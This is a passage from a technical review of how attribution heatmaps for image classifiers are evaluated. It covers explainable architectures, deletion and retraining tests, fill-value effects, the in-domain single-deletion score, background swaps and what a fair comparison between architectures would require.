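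$$S_c(x)=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}w_c^{\top}\phi(x_p)$$

Each term belongs to one place in the image, so the terms themselves form the heatmap. But a BagNet can't use the relation between distant parts, such as whether a beak is above or below a foot.

B-cos networks keep the layers of an ordinary network but change how each unit responds. An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum $w^{\top}x$. A B-cos unit uses a weight vector of length 1 and multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input:

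$$\text{output}=w^{\top}x\;\big|\cos(x,w)\big|^{B-1}$$

With $B=2$, the weighted sum is halved when the input is at 60 degrees to the weights and unchanged when the two are perfectly aligned. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter for the class. The network has no bias terms, so its whole computation for one image is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, $S(x)=W(x)\,x$. The heatmap for class $c$ multiplies each input value by its weight in row $c$, and the results add up exactly to the class score. The input also includes a negative of the image so that black pixels can contribute.

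The design grew out of the dynamic alignment networks for which Böhle and colleagues devised the grid game. Here too, the grid scores depended on more than architecture. When Böhle and colleagues increased a setting that scales down the output during training, the scores improved, while accuracy on small photographs was 93.6% at a low setting and 93.2% at a high one.

In the FunnyBirds tests, Hesse and colleagues compared networks of this type with an ordinary ResNet-50. The last column shows how often removing a background object lowered the class score by less than 5%:

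| Network and heatmap | Accuracy | Correctness | Class test | Background ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, own map | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, own map | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ProtoPNet, own explanation | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

BagNet had the best overall score of the 24 combinations of network and method, as expected, since its map is so close to its computation. But RISE on the ordinary vision transformer scored slightly higher on correctness alone, at 0.79. The 2024 benchmark by Hesse and colleagues also found an advantage for explainable networks on real photographs, so the result isn't limited to cartoon birds.

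A design meant to be explainable can also fail. ProtoPNet explains its decisions by showing patches of training images that resemble patches of the new image. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 of its patches and found that only 510 touched the same bird part as their supposed match. ProtoPNet's correctness score is well below chance, although Hesse and colleagues caution against directly comparing such different types of explanation.

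The B-cos map breaks down the class score exactly, yet its correctness is only 0.69. The matrix $W(x)$ depends on the image, so removing the beak can also change the weights on the tail. A map that accounts exactly for the score on one image can therefore mispredict how the score changes when a part is removed.

B-cos also shows that a more accurate heatmap doesn't imply a more focused network. Its map was more accurate than any that Hesse and colleagues tested on the ordinary ResNet-50. But removing a background object lowered the B-cos network's class score by 5% or more in 13% of cases, while a drop that large almost never happened with the ordinary network. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the 5% cut-off depends on the scale of the scores and the B-cos network was trained with a different loss. Fresz and colleagues noticed something similar in photographs, where B-cos maps tended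 to highlight the upper left corner. They suggest that a network without bias terms may use stable features, such as the edges of the image, as a substitute. If so, the maps correctly show that the network is using an irrelevant part of the image.

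## Deletion tests and direct tests of reliance

FunnyBirds measures reliance by redrawing a scene with one part missing. Researchers can't redraw an ordinary photograph that neatly, so they cover some of its pixels and record how the network's output changes. They usually do this to check whether a heatmap is faithful, but similar experiments can also measure how much a network relies on the object or the background without using a heatmap.

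### Deletion and insertion

In the usual deletion test, software ranks the pixels of an image by their heatmap scores and replaces them with a neutral value, starting with the highest. It records the network's output $f$ after each step. If $x^{(i)}$ is the image with its top $i$ pixels replaced, out of $d$, the deletion score is the average height of the resulting curve:

$$\text{Deletion}=\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{i=0}^{d}f\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

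A low score on the deletion test is good, because the output should fall quickly if the heatmap highlights the pixels that matter. The insertion test starts with every pixel replaced and restores them in the same order, so a high score is good. Petsiuk and colleagues used both tests to evaluate RISE.

Both scores are reasonable for comparing two heatmaps of the same network, but they are less suited to comparing different networks. Hesse and colleagues point out that the scores depend directly on the network's output, so they can change merely because its calibration (the relation between its confidence and how often it is right) changes.

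Suppose a network has to choose between "cow" and "horse". Three patches of a photograph raise its logit for "cow" (the raw score that goes into the softmax) above its logit for "horse" by 2, 1 and 0.5. A second network is an exact copy except that it doubles every logit. It picks the same class for every image, ranks the patches in the same order, and has the same gradient heatmap after rescaling. Yet its deletion curve is higher:

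| Patches deleted | Original lead of "cow" | Probability of "cow", original | Probability of "cow", doubled logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.73 | 0.80 |

On insertion, the original network's lead grows from 0 to 2, 3 and 3.5, and the average probability is 0.83 for the original and 0.87 for the copy. Doubling the logits therefore makes the same heatmap look worse on deletion and better on insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues found this pattern when they compared standard networks with their less confident, adversarially trained versions.

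Simple corrections don't solve the problem. Dividing each deletion curve by its starting value gives 0.75 and 0.80, and using logits instead of probabilities doubles the copy's score. In later work, Böhle and colleagues tested only the 250 images classified correctly with the most confidence. This brings the starting points closer together, but Hesse and colleagues object that such images may not be typical.

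### Unfamiliar images and retraining

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training set, so a drop in the network's confidence may be due to the lost evidence or just to the unfamiliarity of the image.

Architectures may also differ in how they handle missing pixels. A vision transformer can leave out the tokens of deleted patches, whereas an ordinary convolutional network needs some value at every pixel.

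Hooker, Erhan, Kindermans and Kim proposed a remedy in 2019, which they called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has three steps:

1. Make a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Delete the same share of each image, say the top 30% of its pixels.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.

The new network is trained throughout on images with deleted pixels, so these images no longer differ from its training data. If accuracy falls a lot, the heatmaps presumably found important pixels.

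But ROAR requires training new networks for every attribution method and every level of deletion. This takes a lot of computation, and Hesse and colleagues add that the methods are then no longer compared on the same network. The new networks may also learn to use different evidence. If the original network recognised cows by their heads, a new one trained on headless cows can learn to use the pasture. Its accuracy may hardly fall, even though the heatmap correctly marked the heads as what the original network used. ROAR therefore measures how much useful information remains in the images after deletion, which may not show what the original network relied on.

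Rong and colleagues showed in 2022 that the shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. If a heatmap marks a cow perfectly, deleting the marked pixels leaves a cow-shaped hole. A new network trained on such images can learn to recognise the outline, so its accuracy stays high and the perfect heatmap looks useless.

Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD ("remove and debias"), which replaces deleted pixels with noisy estimates so that the deletion itself reveals less information. Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, object that these estimates are still real pixel values, and nobody can guarantee that their effect on the prediction is neutral.

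### What replaces the deleted pixels

The same objection applies to every fill-in, including plain black, since a network has no pixel value that means "nothing here". The choice matters even for a weighted sum of pixels. If pixel $i$ has value $x_i$ and weight $w_i$, replacing it with the value $b$ lowers the output by

$$w_i(x_i-b)$$

Suppose one pixel has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and another has a value of 0.4 and a weight of 3. With a black fill ($b=0$), deleting them lowers the output by 0.9 and 1.2, so the second pixel matters more. With a mid-grey fill ($b=0.5$), deleting the first lowers the output by 0.4 and deleting the second raises it by 0.3. A heatmap that ranks the second pixel first would pass the test with the black fill and fail the one with the grey fill, even though we know exactly how the function computes its output.

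*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, varying only the fill that replaced deleted pixels. The fills included random noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion test's ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill, and it was just as unreliable on a vision transformer. Someone promoting a method could therefore choose a fill that favours it.

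They also offer proofs for weighted sums. With a black fill, methods that rank pixels by $x_iw_i$ get the best possible deletion score. These include gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE. When the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best, because they rank pixels by $w_i$ alone. The second proof seems to have a sign error, since noise that is positive on average raises the output wherever the weight is positive. But with either sign, the best order under added noise ignores the pixels' own values, so the best ranking still depends on how the test changes the pixels.

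Insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet-50, but for a worrying reason. Picard and colleagues used the network's features to measure how far each altered image was from its nearest neighbour in the training set. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training set, while most of the deletion score came from images fairly similar to it. Insertion therefore seems to favour heatmaps that quickly make an unfamiliar image look normal again. Blücher and colleagues had suggested subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a stable ranking, but that ranking also changed when Picard and colleagues tried more fills.

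The fills that removed the most information also produced the strangest images. Many of these fills did not work as blanks, because the network confidently predicted a class for an image containing only the fill.

A generative model can produce a more natural fill, but it may put back what the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The deletion test removes the snow first, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow.

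Their own solution is to search for an image that brings the activations just before the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. They did this for nine networks and got very different images. This complicates comparisons between architectures, because the same grey patch might be nearly blank to one network and resemble fog to another. But if each network gets its own blank image, the networks no longer receive the same altered photographs.

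### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse and colleagues designed the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) to avoid most of these problems. "In-domain" means that the altered images resemble those the network was trained on. The test divides each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid of patches and deletes at most one patch at a time.

Before the test, they fine-tune the network for 30 epochs (passes through the training set), replacing one random patch with a flat fill in half of the training images. The test uses only whole photographs and photographs with one missing patch, so the network has been trained on both kinds. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the image or its label, so the hole can't reveal the class. They can also test every attribution method on the same fine-tuned network.

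They then delete each patch in turn and record how far the logit for the correct class $t$ falls. For image $n$ and patch $m$, the drop is

$$d_{n,m}=S_t(x_n)-S_t(x_n\text{ without patch }m)$$

If $A_{n,m}$ is the sum of the heatmap's scores in that patch, the final score over $N$ images is

$$\mathrm{IDSDS}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho\big((A_{n,1},\dots,A_{n,16}),\,(d_{n,1},\dots,d_{n,16})\big)$$

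where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation.

A case with only four patches shows the calculation. Let the drops be 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the heatmap's sums 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. By size of drop, the patches rank 1, 2, 3, 4. By heatmap score, they rank 1, 4, 2, 3. The ranks differ by 0, 2, 1 and 1, so

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\,(0^2+2^2+1^2+1^2)}{4\,(4^2-1)}=1-\frac{36}{60}=0.4$$

If the network doubled all its logits, the drops would be 6, 2, 1 and 0.4, but their order would be the same and the score would still be 0.4. This makes the test much better suited than incremental deletion to comparing networks.

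Fine-tuning could change what a network relies on, so Hesse and colleagues checked how similar the original and fine-tuned versions were. Accuracy on whole photographs rose from 76.1% to 76.9% for ResNet-50 and from 81.4% to 82.7% for the vision transformer. The probability of the correct class changed by an average of 0.049 for ResNet-50 and 0.028 for VGG-16, while the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16 differed from each other by 0.133.

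Fine-tuning made the networks more accurate on images with missing patches. When the most damaging patch was removed from each image, ResNet-50's accuracy was 41.9% before fine-tuning and 54.0% after. The results therefore apply to a network that is similar to the original but somewhat less sensitive to losing a patch.

The ranking of methods also depended far less on the fill than in Picard and colleagues' deletion tests. When Hesse and colleagues used random values or a blurred image as the fill, in both fine-tuning and testing, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.99 and 0.96. They tried only three fills, but it makes sense that a fill would matter less once the network has been trained on it.

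Rankings from five fine-tuning runs also agreed almost perfectly. But all five started from a pretrained ResNet-50, so their agreement doesn't show how much the scores would vary between networks trained from scratch.

The size of the patches matters more. With 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, which makes them hard to tell apart. The test also can't show whether a heatmap marks the right pixels inside a patch.

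### How faithful the heatmaps were

The table compares the new score with two older tests, all on ResNet-50. The middle column uses single deletions without the fine-tuning. Higher is better in all three columns.

| Method | Incremental deletion | Single deletion, no fine-tuning | IDSDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
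| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Plain gradient | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Input × gradient | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.049 |

Grad-CAM ranks first on both older tests but second on IDSDS. Its lead over Integrated Gradients on the older tests seems to have depended partly on how the network responded to unfamiliar images.

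The best general-purpose method scored about 0.25, so its ranking of the 16 patches agreed only weakly with the measured drops. Networks designed to be explainable scored higher with their own maps, at 0.314 for the B-cos ResNet-50 and 0.797 for BagNet-33.

SmoothGrad lowered the score of every method that Hesse and colleagues combined it with. Yet in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, it raised every network's pointing scores on photographs compared with the plain gradient. A procedure that makes heatmaps less noisy and moves their peaks onto the object can therefore make them less faithful.

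Taking absolute values, a common step in rendering, cut the best method's score from 0.255 to 0.125, but raised it from 0.198 to 0.273 on incremental deletion. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the heatmap after each deletion instead of using the original throughout, the signed maps did best on incremental deletion too. A likely reason for the difference is that a heatmap's signs are informative about small changes to the image, but less so once most of it has been deleted.

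### How design affects faithfulness

Hesse and colleagues plot the scores for other networks without giving exact figures, but the plots clearly show which scores are higher. Most attribution methods were more faithful on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and less faithful on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. On the transformer, attention rollout ranked in the middle, and a version of relevance propagation made for transformers tied for first with Integrated Gradients.

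They also changed one part of the design at a time, which gives better evidence about architecture than comparing whole networks. Scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 50, 101 and 152 layers, and a wider ResNet-50 scored lower with almost every method. Removing batch normalisation from ResNet-50 raised the scores of all the methods they examined, and removing the remaining bias terms raised almost all of them further. Depth, batch normalisation and bias terms had the same effects in VGG networks.

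Hesse and colleagues also found that more accurate networks tended to have a lower best IDSDS. But ResNet-50 lost fairly little accuracy in exchange for more faithful heatmaps. Its accuracy before fine-tuning was 76.1% with batch normalisation, 75.8% without it, and 73.5% without either batch normalisation or bias terms.

As with FunnyBirds, the score measures only how well a heatmap describes its own network, so none of these results shows which parts of an image a network uses. One network might recognise a cow by its head and another by the pasture, and both could have heatmaps with a perfect score of 1. The score doesn't measure noise either, because a heatmap can rank the patches correctly or wrongly whether it is smooth or speckled.

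A high score may also be harder to achieve on some networks. Patches that contain similar evidence, such as a bird's tail and wings, can each look unimportant when removed alone, so the order of their drops may depend on minor details. The accuracy figures offer some support for this explanation. Removing the most damaging patch reduced accuracy by about 26 percentage points for the fine-tuned VGG-16, 23 for ResNet-50 and 18 for ViT-B/16, and their faithfulness scores follow the same order. Between ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, the loss shrank from 27 points to 21, and faithfulness also fell.

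BagNet-33 is an exception, because it lost only 13 points but had by far the highest score. It computes its class score by averaging over small areas of the image, so the effect of each area hardly depends on the others. How patches interact may therefore matter more than how much each one contributes. When patches interact strongly, one number per patch can't describe the network's behaviour well.

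A fair comparison also needs the same images for every network. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) applies IDSDS to the same three architectures but tests each network only on the images it classified correctly, which leaves 7,663 images for ResNet-50, 7,189 for VGG-16 and 8,285 for ViT-B/16. This is sensible for ranking methods within one network, which is the paper's purpose here. However, a difference between the networks' scores could come partly from the images, since the most accurate network's set may include more of the difficult ones.

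### When the ranking of methods changes

Deletion scores, like localisation scores, rank attribution methods differently from one network to another. Duan and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on six convolutional networks and four sets of images. In one version of the test, they deleted the highest-scoring pixels first, which should reduce accuracy quickly if the heatmap is good. In the other, they deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first, which should reduce accuracy slowly.

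Two rankings counted as strongly correlated if Spearman's correlation was above 0.8. When only the network changed, this happened in 2 of 18 comparisons, both between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on photographs of food. Relevance propagation, for example, came last for Inception-v4 on ImageNet but did much better for ResNet-18 and VGG-19. When only the set of images changed, rankings were strongly correlated in 5 of 18 comparisons. The two orders of deletion never gave strongly correlated rankings, even for the same network and images. ROAD didn't help, as none of the correlations between the four cases tested with it was strong.

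The rankings stayed nearly the same through the later stages of a single training run. But checkpoints from one run have a lot in common, so this is weak evidence about separately trained networks.

With only eight methods, small differences between close scores can change the ranking, and 0.8 is a high threshold. Hesse and colleagues found fairly stable rankings across their three architectures, possibly because their test avoids unfamiliar images. The two studies also disagree about particular methods. Input times gradient ranked first overall in Duan and colleagues' study but scored only 0.07 on ResNet-50 in Hesse and colleagues' study. Both studies ranked Integrated Gradients fairly high, which makes it a safer choice, but even its best score, about 0.25, is low.

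Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark also includes two scores that compare heatmap values with changes in output after part of the input has been modified.

### Changing the object or the background

A researcher can test which of two networks relies more on the object by changing the photograph, without using a heatmap. Given an outline of the object, software can remove the background, remove the object, or paste the object onto another background. In 2020 Xiao, Engstrom, Ilyas and Madry used such images to study how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds. In their Mixed-Rand version, each object appears on a background from another photograph, so the background no longer correlates with the label.

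*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested the object and the background separately. Removing the natural background lowered accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points across models. With only the background visible, six representative models named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average. The networks therefore relied mainly on the object but also used its surroundings.

The study also tested a wider set of 35 models, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's top five. On this measure, accuracy from the background alone reached about 40%. BEiT, a family of transformers, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, scored highest. The other convolutional networks scored lower, as did CLIP models, which learn from pairs of images and captions. Use of the background therefore didn't divide neatly between transformers and convolutional networks, and training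 may matter as much as architecture.

A network that can classify an empty field as "cow" may still not use the field when a cow is standing in it. BEiT and ConvNeXt may also do better on backgrounds because they are better classifiers overall. Cutting out an object leaves a picture with an artificial background, so part of the 12 to 16 points could come from how unnatural that background looks.

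Swapping backgrounds keeps the picture more natural, but the pasted object may still have visible edges or the wrong lighting. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) controls for this with a second swap. It tested vision-language models, which match images with text, on 23,176 composite pictures of land and water birds. Both swaps kept the bird, its position and its size the same. One moved the bird to the other type of background, for instance from water to land, while the control moved it to a different scene of the same type.

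The study compared how much each swap changed the margin, the lead of the originally predicted class over its rival:

$$R=\frac{\text{average size of the change after a swap to the other type}}{\text{average size of the change after a swap within the same type}}$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that land and water made no difference beyond the effect of changing the scene. The ratios were 1.67 for the encoder labelled OpenAI, 1.56 for LAION, and 1.39 for SigLIP, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. Moving a bird from its usual type of background to the other type also reduced accuracy in all 12 comparisons in the study.

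This ratio is more useful for comparing models than a plain fall in probability, because doubling all of a model's scores would double both the top and the bottom of the fraction and leave $R$ unchanged. The result is therefore fairly direct evidence that the type of background had a smaller relative effect on SigLIP than on the other two. According to the study, variation between scenes and traces of the pasting limit any causal conclusion. The control reduces these problems but doesn't remove them, because a duck pasted onto a forest may look more artificial than one pasted onto another lake.

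Background swaps could also show whether models with higher pointing scores rely less on the background. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, used pointing scores and swapped backgrounds, but for different purposes. They trained CLIP, a vision transformer and a ResNet-101 with a penalty that applied when the regions most important to the prediction lay outside the object, and tested them with the pointing game. As a control, they trained other copies on Mixed-Rand images without the penalty and measured those copies' accuracy on ordinary photographs.

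Across six combinations of network and image set, accuracy averaged 68.6% with the penalty and 67.4% with the swapped backgrounds. But Chen and colleagues don't report how swapping a test image's background changed the trained networks' outputs, so their study can't show whether better pointing scores meant less reliance on the background. They state that pointing scores alone don't establish causal reliance.

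The pointing scores also ranked the three networks inconsistently. After ordinary fine-tuning, CLIP scored 24% and ResNet-101 scored 40% with RISE on one set of images. With LIMA, a method that looks for a small set of regions sufficient for the prediction, both scored about 45%. In the paper's first version, ResNet-101 scored 62% with LIMA on the same set and the vision transformer scored 44%. In the revised version, which averages three training runs, the transformer scored 49% and ResNet-101 scored 45%.

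A further experiment, on a model that operates a phone by clicking on the screen, shows that localisation and performance can move in opposite directions. Rewarding successful clicks raised the success rate from 84.6% to 87.7%, while the share of heatmaps that pointed to the correct button fell from 82% to 77%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences may be partly chance.

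### Showing one network's regions to another

In 2024 Jiang, Khorram and Li proposed cross-testing, which compares the information that different networks can use. A heatmap identifies the regions most important to one network, and a second network then classifies the image using only those regions.

With invented figures for a ResNet and a vision transformer, the results might look like this. Each cell gives the average probability of the correct class when only 20% of the image is visible:

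| Source of the visible regions | Shown to the ResNet | Shown to the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet's heatmap | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Transformer's heatmap | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Random regions | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The safest comparisons are within a column, because the network and its calibration stay the same. The ResNet does almost as well with the transformer's regions as with its own, but the transformer does much worse with the ResNet's regions than with its own, and hardly better than with random ones. We would learn little from comparing 0.70 with 0.65, because one network may be more confident than the other.

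Two heatmaps that look completely different can therefore mark regions that are equally useful to both networks. That result would undermine a claim that the networks need different information. In the table, however, the ResNet's regions seem to lack something the transformer needs, perhaps a second part of the object or some of its surroundings.

Cross-testing has some of the weaknesses of insertion. A picture with 80% of its area missing is unfamiliar to both networks, and scattered regions may cause one of them more trouble than a single block. The result also depends on the attribution method. If a poor method produced the transformer's heatmap, both networks might do badly with the regions it highlights, even if the transformer normally relied on parts that the ResNet could use just as well. A network that recognises the object from another network's regions may also rely on something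 else when the whole photograph is visible.

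## What a fair comparison would require

Background swaps and cross-testing can show that two networks use different information. But the difference may come from their training data, their size or the luck of a single training run, rather than from their architecture. To support a claim about architecture, a researcher would have to do the following, in this order:

1. Decide whether the claim is about focus, localisation or reliance, and choose a measure for it.
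2. Match the training data and recipe and, where possible, accuracy and size.
3. Train several runs of each architecture.
4. Choose the images by a rule written down in advance.
5. Make heatmaps with several methods that work on both architectures, and check how faithful each method is on each network.
6. Bring all the heatmaps to one resolution and one rendering.
7. Compare the scores with chance floors and with untrained networks.
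8. Change the object and the background, and measure what happens to the output.
9. Compare the architectures with paired statistics, counting training runs rather than images, and correct for the number of tests.

### Stating the claim

A fair comparison requires researchers to choose their claim before measuring. Otherwise they can measure focus, localisation and reliance, then report whichever favours the new architecture. Each claim needs its own measure. The Gini coefficient on a common grid could measure focus, and the energy pointing game with pixel-level masks could measure localisation. Testing reliance requires changing the photograph itself, with heatmaps only as illustrations. "Less noisy" is a claim about the maps and also needs a measure, such as the share of a map's strength that lies in fine detail.

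It helps to write all this down before training starts. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that learn to act in small grid worlds, did this when comparing an LSTM with a network without memory. Before the first run, a plan file fixed the architectures, the task, the training budget and the rule for choosing 30 random seeds. A plan for comparing heatmaps would also fix the images, the attribution methods, the layer for Grad-CAM, the rendering and the main score.

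### Matching the networks

The two architectures should be trained on the same images, with the same pretraining, augmentation (random changes such as crops and flips) and image size. Otherwise an effect of training can look like an effect of architecture. For example, adversarial training alone makes gradient maps cleaner. Network size also matters, but Nishankar and colleagues leave a comparison of networks with equal parameter counts to future work.

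Different architectures can often reach nearly the same accuracy. Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), trained a ResNet50, an EfficientNet-b0 (a smaller convolutional network) and a vision transformer called DeiT on RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs in 45 classes. The networks' test accuracies were 95.4%, 95.5% and 95.7%, respectively.

However, EfficientNet's recipe had a learning rate ten times as high as the others and at most 15 epochs of training instead of 60. A recipe that suits one architecture may handicap another, so training them all the same way can leave them with different accuracies. A reasonable compromise is to use the same data and augmentation, and spend the same effort tuning the learning rate and training length for each architecture. If a second comparison with identical recipes gives the same result, differences in recipe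 probably don't explain it.

### Counting runs, not images

Testing one ResNet and one transformer on 1,000 photographs shows precisely how those two networks differ, but not how much another pair would. Drawing a conclusion about architectures from this test is like comparing the heights of people in two countries by measuring one person from each a thousand times.

*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) explains that accuracy varies between runs, which makes it hard to tell whether a design choice made a real difference or "just got lucky". Yet reporting a single run has become common practice in computer vision, according to *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021).

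*Memory or a Clock?* gives a formula that carries over to heatmaps. If a researcher averages a score over $R$ training runs and $N$ images, and makes each heatmap $K$ times, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{image}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{image}}}{RN}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{RNK}$$

The first term comes from differences between runs and the second from differences between images. The third arises because different runs do better on different images, and the last comes from randomness in the heatmap method itself, as in RISE. When both architectures are tested on the same images, whatever makes an image equally hard for both cancels out of the difference between their scores.

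Adding images does not reduce the first term. Suppose $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 0.027, $\sigma_{\text{run}\times\text{image}}$ is 0.25, and the other two terms are negligible. With one run and 1,000 images, the variance is about 0.00079. Using 10,000 images lowers the variance by only 7%, whereas training five runs and keeping 1,000 images lowers it by 80%.

Repeated measurements on the same run don't count as extra runs. For example, *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026), a study of an alternative training algorithm, averages three repeated draws of one random component in its original experiments before counting each run once. It also never pools the seeds used during development with those used to confirm the result. Similarly, in a heatmap comparison, a run someone looked at while choosing the method shouldn't count as evidence later.

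Changing only the seed may still be too narrow. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) argues that an architecture represents a family of networks, including those trained with other learning rates and settings, and that varying the seed alone samples "a small biased slice" of it. Five runs that differ only in seed therefore support a claim about the architecture trained with those settings. For a broader claim, the settings should vary too.

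### Choosing images and settings

Drawing the images at random from the test set, with the seed stated in the plan, prevents anyone from choosing photographs that favor one network. Every heatmap should explain the correct label, so that a "cow" map from one network isn't compared with a "horse" map from another. The main analysis can use only the images that all the runs classify correctly, as long as the paper also reports how many it excluded and how the results change when they are included, since the excluded images will tend to be harder.

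Researchers should use the same rule to choose the photographs for the printed figure. They could draw them at random, or pick those where the gap between the two architectures is closest to its median.

Methods with adjustable settings need a separate set of images for tuning. *Playing the Network Backward* searched 2,021 configurations on 50 validation photographs, then tested the chosen configurations once on 565 other photographs. With that many configurations, the best score on the tuning images is partly due to luck. Each network should get the same search, because tuning only the new architecture's heatmaps would give it an advantage.

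### Choosing methods and checking them

A fair comparison should use at least two heatmap methods, one that uses gradients, such as Integrated Gradients, and one that uses only the model's inputs and outputs, such as RISE. If the two methods rank the architectures differently, the ranking depends at least partly on the method.

A fair comparison can include Grad-CAM, but it needs to specify the procedure for each network. Grad-CAM usually discards negative values, but Klein and colleagues used absolute values for transformers because the maps would otherwise often have been empty. They also used different relevance propagation rules for the two types of network.

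A method also has to be reasonably faithful to both networks. The in-domain single-deletion score, which compares a heatmap with the effects of removing single patches, can be used to check this. If a method scores 0.25 on one network and 0.03 on the other, its maps give some information about the first network and almost none about the second, and the researcher should drop the method from the comparison.

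Some popular faithfulness scores would not help here. Nishankar and colleagues tried faithfulness correlation, which blacks out random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the heatmap's values. Average scores were between −0.072 and 0.085 across all methods and networks, while scores for individual images typically varied by about 0.23 around their average. A statistical test found no evidence that the methods differed ($p=0.57$). Grad-CAM's faithfulness estimate, a related score, was 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S.

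### When the metrics disagree

Using more metrics doesn't automatically solve this problem. Klein and colleagues built LATEC, a benchmark that tests 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics on photographs, 3D scans and point clouds. Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, six robustness to small changes, and three complexity, meaning how concise a map is. For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics for one property ranked it more consistently than random rankings would. On images, the faithfulness metrics did so in only 44% of cases on average, and never for occlusion.

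An average can hide such disagreement completely. LRP Attention, which filters a transformer's attention weights by their relevance to the class, has the same average faithfulness rank in LATEC as Integrated Gradients. These are some of the ranks behind the averages, where 1 is best and 17 worst:

| Faithfulness metric | Integrated Gradients | LRP Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 10 | 1 |
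| ROAD | 12 | 1 |
| Deletion | 1 | 6 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 4 | 16 |
| Sufficiency | 13 | 17 |
| Average over all 11 metrics | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Pixel flipping alters pixels in order of their scores, and sufficiency checks whether images with similar heatmaps get the same label. Integrated Gradients and LRP Attention have the same median rank, 6, but LRP Attention's ranks vary more across metrics, with a standard deviation of 6.0 compared with 3.8 for Integrated Gradients.

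Klein and colleagues found that part of the disagreement comes from how the metrics work. Occlusion, which covers a large square of the image, ranks third on a metric that replaces whole regions, but 16th on pixel flipping and 15th on deletion, which remove finer detail. Metrics with similar procedures tend to agree, while ROAD's rankings correlate negatively with those of the pixel-by-pixel tests whose faults it was designed to fix. A paper that uses three variants of deletion may therefore report three agreeing results that provide little more evidence than one would.

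Metrics can agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. LATEC's three complexity metrics almost always agreed. They gave Grad-CAM maps higher complexity scores than most pixel-level maps, but Klein and colleagues judged the Grad-CAM maps less noisy by eye. All three metrics treat each pixel separately, so they don't measure whether the bright pixels are next to one another. They would be a poor basis for claiming that one architecture's maps are less noisy than another's.

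Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods on each metric separately, then reporting the mean, median and standard deviation of the ranks. This is sound for choosing a method, but their main tables average over datasets and architectures before ranking, which would remove the differences between architectures. Ranks also do not show how large a difference is. For two architectures, it is better to report the actual difference on every metric, with its uncertainty, and to name the main metric in advance.

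In LATEC, Klein and colleagues found that method rankings mostly carried over between architectures, whereas Nishankar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between networks in their benchmark. Despite the apparent conflict, both results may be right, because the first covers faithfulness, robustness and complexity on three image networks, and the second covers pointing scores on eight, including two with linear attention. Both studies single out the Grad-CAM family as unreliable across architectures. LATEC used 50 images per score. It didn't retrain its networks with different seeds, so it can't show how much of any difference is due to the training run.

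### Resolution, rendering and baselines

Reducing fine heatmaps to the coarsest grid in the comparison is safer than enlarging coarse ones. A 224 × 224 gradient map and a 14 × 14 map from a plain vision transformer both divide evenly into a 7 × 7 grid, so averaging within each cell gives them the same resolution as Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50. This keeps a difference in grid size from looking like a difference in focus. It also limits the comparison to coarse features, so claims about fine detail need methods that work at the pixel level on both networks.

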